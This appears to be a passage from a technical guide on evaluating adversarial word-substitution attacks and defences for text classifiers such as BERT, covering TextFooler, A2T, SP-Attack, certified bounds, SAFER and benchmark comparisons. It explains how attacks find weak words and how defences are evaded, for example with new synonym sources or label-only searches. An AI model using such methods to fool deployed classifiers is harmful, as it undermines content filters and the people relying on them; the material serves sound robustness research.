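4. **Set a query limit.** Include the queries used to rank words. If the program records how many queries each success took, one long run gives the success rate at every lower limit, provided the search doesn't adjust itself to the limit.
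5. **Use more than one attack on each model.** Count a text as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds. A model may resist TextFooler only because its weak points involve words that TextFooler's vectors don't cover.
6. **Repeat the test.** Train each model at least three times with different random seeds, and run searches that involve chance several times too. Report the range as well as the average.
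7. **Have people check a sample** from every attack and model, using the label check described earlier.
8. **Save the details.** Report the versions of the library, model and dataset, and publish the full list of settings that the program prints. Ahmed and colleagues set a good example by storing the original and altered text, both predictions, their confidence and the number of queries for every attack.

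Using the same texts also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two attacks run on the same 500 texts, and 60 texts fool the model only under the first attack and 35 only under the second. The first attack's success rate is 5 points higher, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference is probably real. If each attack had used its own 500 texts, the margin would have been about 6 points for success rates near 50%, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

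### A model results table

The figures below are invented. They compare two classifiers under the same attack, with a limit of 1,000 queries per text.

| Model | Accuracy before | Success rate (range) | Accuracy after | Valid success rate | Accuracy after valid attacks | Words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 60.0% (57–63%) | 36.0% | 42.0% | 52.2% | 12% | 180 |
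| B | 86.0% | 50.0% (46–54%) | 43.0% | 40.0% | 51.6% | 14% | 210 |

- **Accuracy before** is the model's accuracy on the sampled texts.
- **Success rate** is an average over three trained copies of the model, and the range gives the lowest and highest copy.
- **Accuracy after** counts every reported success as an error.
- **Valid success rate** assumes that people accepted the original label for 70% of the altered texts for model A and 80% for model B.
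- **Accuracy after valid attacks** ignores the successes that people rejected.
- **Words changed** is the average over successful attacks.
- **Median queries** covers all attacked texts, including failures. The median is better than the mean here, since a few long texts can raise the mean a lot.

Model B looks clearly more robust when judged by attack success rate or accuracy after the attack. When invalid texts no longer count, model A is 0.6 points ahead, a gap far too small to matter with 500 texts. Someone choosing between the two could reasonably pick model A for its higher accuracy on ordinary text.

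## Measuring whether a defence works

A defence is a change to a classifier or its training that should make the classifier harder to fool. The defended model's worst-case accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its after-attack accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly. An attack fools it on 30 of those, which leaves an after-attack accuracy of 60%. Of the remaining 60 reviews, 45 can be proved safe from any allowed substitution. For the other 15, both the attack and the proof failed, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 45% and 60%. If trying every combination of synonyms showed that the model can be fooled on eight of the 15, the worst-case accuracy would be 52%.

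After-attack accuracy and certified accuracy give upper and lower bounds on a model's true robust accuracy only if the attack and the proof allow the same substitutions. Either score can also rise without the model becoming harder to fool. After-attack accuracy rises if a defence merely makes the attack's search less effective, and certified accuracy rises if someone finds a tighter proof.

### Three conflicting results on adversarial training

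The simplest defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the training texts, adds the successful alterations with their original labels, and trains the model on the larger set.

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the IMDB training set and retrained their LSTM network. It classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly, but it was no more robust on test reviews. In the original TextFooler experiments, however, training BERT on altered MR reviews raised its after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 18.7% and increased the share of words the attack had to change from 16.7% to 21.0%.

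Morris and colleagues repeated the MR test with five random seeds. They added either 7,382 texts from TextFooler or 825 from its stricter version, TFAdjusted, to the training data and found no significant change in robustness. Results varied a lot between seeds and between epochs (passes through the training data), so a seven-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of improved robustness. Morris and colleagues suggest that the TextFooler experiments may have trained one model on each training set and happened to get a better one.

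In all three studies, the altered texts came from attacks on the model before retraining. The retrained model may have new weak points that those texts do not cover. Attacking the model again as it learns would help cover them, but it takes far more computing time.

### A2T makes the training cheaper

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed the A2T attack to be fast enough for repeated use. It ranks words by gradient instead of deleting them one by one, finds replacements in a saved list of neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, and checks similarity with a small encoder that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

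Training starts with one ordinary epoch. Before each of the next three epochs, A2T attacks the current model until the number of altered texts reaches 20% of the training set size. The model then trains on both the original and the altered texts. The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, based on three runs.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
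| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

The model resisted A2T much better on all three datasets. On IMDB it also resisted every other attack better, including two that take their candidates from dictionaries. On MR its resistance to the other attacks barely improved, except against particle swarm, a result that fits the finding by Morris and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly on all three datasets, for example from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB.

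Yoo and Qi also gave the trained model 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled the untrained one. On IMDB, it classified 94% of TextFooler's old examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded on 66% of reviews. A developer who retests a defence only on saved examples will greatly overestimate how well it works.

### Proofs from interval bounds

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an untried combination of synonyms may still fool the model. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved robustness for a fixed table of synonyms. The median IMDB review had 10^31 possible versions under their table, so they calculated a range that contains the model's outputs for all of them.

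For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of the word and its synonyms. It then uses these ranges to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce, up to the final output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, no combination of these synonyms can change the classifier's prediction.

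The ranges can be too wide. Suppose a toy model represents each word by two numbers and labels a one-word review negative if they add up to less than 3. "Dull" is (2, 0), and its synonyms are "boring" (1, 1) and "dim" (0, 2). All three add up to 2, so the model labels each of them negative. But the method records only that each number lies between 0 and 2, so it must also allow for (2, 2). That adds up to 4, so the proof fails even though no word has those numbers.

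Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model to have narrow ranges. Their training minimises

(1 − k) × ordinary loss + k × upper bound on the worst-case loss

The ranges start small and grow to full size during training, while the weight k rises from zero. The model also learns to arrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into a small box. On IMDB, the trained models had 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for an ordinary model and 35% for one trained on extra altered texts.

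The method works best on shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Proofs from random substitution and voting

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoided this limit by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces the words in each, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the classifier itself.

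An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the set of random replacements for that position. If the two sets overlap heavily, the vote can change only a little. For each word, let q be the smallest share of its replacement set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. Then no combination of swaps can change a label's share of the vote by more than

Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_W)

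The answer is certified if the correct label's lead over the next label is greater than 2Q. For a review with two replaceable words, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, Q is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, so the lead must be above 0.29. A vote of 90% to 10% is certified, but a vote of 60% to 40% is not, because its lead is only 0.20.

With 20 words at 0.95 each, Q would be 0.64 and no vote could be certified. SAFER gets around this by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has no more than 100 words, all of them share the same replacement set, so their overlap is 1 and swapping them cannot affect the vote. The drawback is that chains drift in meaning. Raising the limit on the size of the sets makes the vote steadier but the copies less faithful, as Ye and colleagues found with a convolutional network on IMDB:

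| Maximum size of replacement set | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Interval bounds reached a certified accuracy of 79.7% in the same comparison. SAFER reached 87.4% with BERT. On Amazon reviews, a convolutional network reached only 24.9% with SAFER and 14.0% with interval bounds. SAFER's certificates are statistical because it estimates the vote from a sample of copies. The tester chooses the chance of a false certificate, such as 1%.

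*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.5% certified accuracy on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp for its own method, CISS. It puts the next-best method on IMDB at about 70%, but Ye and colleagues report 87.4% for SAFER. Certified accuracies from different papers therefore can't be ranked against each other.

### Growth bounds and a mislabelled guarantee

Growth bounds limit how fast a model's output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* calculates a matrix M in which each entry is at least as large as the steepest possible slope of one output with respect to one input. If a substitution shifts input j by δ_j, output i can change by at most

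M_i1 × |δ_1| + M_i2 × |δ_2| + …

Training adds the sum of all entries in M to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive. With this method, an epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the model's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, not the share of texts for which the bound guarantees a correct answer. PWWS lowered the same model's accuracy to 76.3%. That is still good compared with 90.2% on unaltered reviews, but it is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

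Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method by also limiting how fast the slopes change. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, and a gain of 23.4 points over the earlier method. The accuracy figure, too, is accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and it covers only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack. The figures for the earlier method come from randomly chosen test texts. Multiplying the new figures by accuracy before the attack puts both on roughly the same scale. The table shows the results for PWWS.

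| Model and dataset | Earlier method | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| Two-way LSTM, IMDB | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Two-way LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

On this scale, S-GBT never does better than the earlier method, and it does clearly worse in three of the four cases. The reported CNN result on IMDB is also higher than that model's accuracy before the attack (79.4%), which would be impossible if both figures covered the same texts.

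The mathematics doesn't support a stronger guarantee either. Bouri and colleagues' bound is the earlier formula plus a second term that is never negative, so for any model it is at best as tight as the earlier bound. For the LSTM, they calculate the new term only for the last step in each direction, but a proof about a whole review would also have to follow the effect of earlier words through the network.

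### A benchmark with limits on the attacker

In 2021, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences under the same attacks. Earlier papers had each tested their own defence with different candidates, query limits and caps on changed words. The benchmark set four limits:

- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- Each word had at most 50 candidates.
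- The attack could change at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, where the texts are longer.
- It could make at most 50 queries per word of text.

Li and colleagues limited how many candidate substitutes an attack could consider and how many words it could change. They chose each limit by loosening it until further loosening did little to help the attacks. They also withheld the attacker's synonym table from the defenders. The accompanying table shows BERT's accuracy with some of the defences.

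| Defence | AG News, before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
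| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB trains the model on word vectors shifted in the most damaging direction, so it needs no synonyms. FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the cap on the size of the shift and takes more steps. It had the best result in three of the table's four attack columns and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. RanMASK takes a vote like SAFER, but hides random words instead of replacing them. The defence in the second row has an unfair advantage because it requires advance knowledge of the attack.

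The benchmark also showed that counting votes can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the table, SAFER averages the classifier's scores over the copies. When it counted votes instead, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues explain that the votes are often nearly unanimous, so a single swap doesn't lower the score and TextFooler skips the word. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from hiding the scores that guide the search. An attack that uses only the predicted label would be a fairer test.

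### Weakness to a single word

Attacks that are allowed to change several words often succeed by changing only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that 66% of CLARE's adversarial examples on MR changed a single word. The same word often worked in many texts. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made a model classify business news as technology.

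They measure this weakness with two numbers. For each word w in the model's vocabulary, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in the text. The model's robustness to single-word changes is then

ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary

Neither number depends on whether a swap preserves meaning, so ρ measures sensitivity to word swaps rather than resistance to valid attacks. Trying every word in every position took 197 GPU hours for BERT on AG News and gave a ρ of 90.9%. A faster method uses gradients to test the most promising swaps first and stops after a long run of failures. It can miss some flips, so it gives an upper bound on ρ.

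SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them at every position. Among the versions that fool the model, it picks one that reads well and stays close to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR reviews, and people judged that 87% of its AG News texts and 93% of its MR texts kept their label. Computing κ requires gradients, but an insider could leak the 50 words to someone without access to the model.

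SP-Defence trains the model on texts with one replaced word, chosen by gradient, at random, or from words typical of other classes. The table shows SP-Attack's success rate against BERT.

| Training | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random replacements | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
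| SP-Defence | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

SP-Defence lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and it reduced the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 tests. It didn't help DistilBERT on MR, where SP-Attack's success rate stayed at about 73%. For BERT on MR, ρ was 99.8% on training texts but only 83.1% on test texts, so developers should measure ρ on texts outside the training set.

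This training keeps the original label whatever the new word is, so the model may learn to ignore a swap from "good" to "bad", a problem that ρ cannot measure. A tester should also check that the model changes its answer when changing one word reverses the meaning.

### When the synonyms come from another source

A defence can fail when the attacker uses synonyms that aren't in the defender's table. Li and colleagues tested three defences that rely on such a table, first using the attacker's table and then a different one. DNE and ASCC train the model on the region between the vectors of a word and its synonyms. The figures are accuracy on the AG News dataset under the TextFooler attack.

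| Defence | Same table as the attacker | Different table |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Accuracy was 19.1% with no defence, so changing the synonym table removed about half of each defence's gain. Even this was a mild test, because the attacker's and defender's tables overlapped. The attacker used counter-fitted vectors and the defender used ordinary ones, but for words in both tables, 73% of the defender's synonyms were also in the attacker's table.

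A certificate also applies only to the substitutions it covers. SAFER had 87.4% certified accuracy on IMDB but 39.5% after-attack accuracy in the benchmark. These results don't contradict each other because the two tests used different synonym tables. Li and colleagues also averaged scores over only 16 copies of each review.

Training a model on attacks that use one source of substitute words can make it weaker against attacks that use another. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on a version of A2T that takes its candidates from a masked language model. On Yelp reviews, the success rate of BAE, which uses the same kind of source, then fell from 37.8% to 31.3%, but that of TextFooler, which uses a different kind, rose from 55.9% to 67.7%.

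### Using LLM-generated synonyms as an independent test

Most of these defences use word vectors, so synonyms from a large language model are a useful outside check. The tester can generate them in context for every test text and save them before the attack, as described earlier. The tester then separates the synonyms in the defence's table from those missing from it. Running the same search on each group, with the same number of synonyms per word, shows how much of the protection depends on the table.

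Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 40% with familiar synonyms, but only from 70% to 63% with new ones. It has cut successful attacks by half in the first case and by a tenth in the second. Evaluators should also test the undefended model on both groups, because the new synonyms may produce weaker or stronger attacks. They should check the labels in each group too, since unfamiliar candidates may include more bad synonyms, which can change a text's correct label.

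The word-vector filter should again be off, because the candidates it rejects are the ones the defence is least likely to have covered.

For a certified defence, the tester can first count how many of the LLM's candidates the table contains. A single word from outside the table voids the certificate for that text. If the table has 60% of the candidates and an attack picks three at random, all three will be in the table about 22% of the time (0.6³).

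### What to ask of a defence

The first question is how much ordinary accuracy it costs. If a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered texts by L points and raises after-attack accuracy by G points, it helps overall only when the share of attacked texts is above

L / (L + G)

On Yahoo! Answers, interval bounds lowered a bidirectional LSTM's ordinary accuracy from 74.7% to 54.3% and raised its accuracy under PWWS from 12.2% to 47.3%. With a 20.4-point loss and a 35.1-point gain, the defence improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than 37% of the incoming texts. FreeLB++ has no such threshold on AG News or IMDB because it did not lower ordinary accuracy there.

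The tester should then check whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence. Testing a defence that hides confidence scores requires an attack that uses only predicted labels, and testing a retrained model requires running the attack again on that model. The query limit also affects the result. TextFooler averaged 488 queries per IMDB review against undefended BERT and 1,702 against SAFER, so a limit of 500 could make SAFER look stronger than it is.

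An evaluation should report results separately for each source of synonyms and include at least one source that the developer didn't use while building or tuning the defence. TextFooler, A2T and the genetic attack all use counter-fitted vectors, so an average over the three wouldn't show a weakness to synonyms from other sources.
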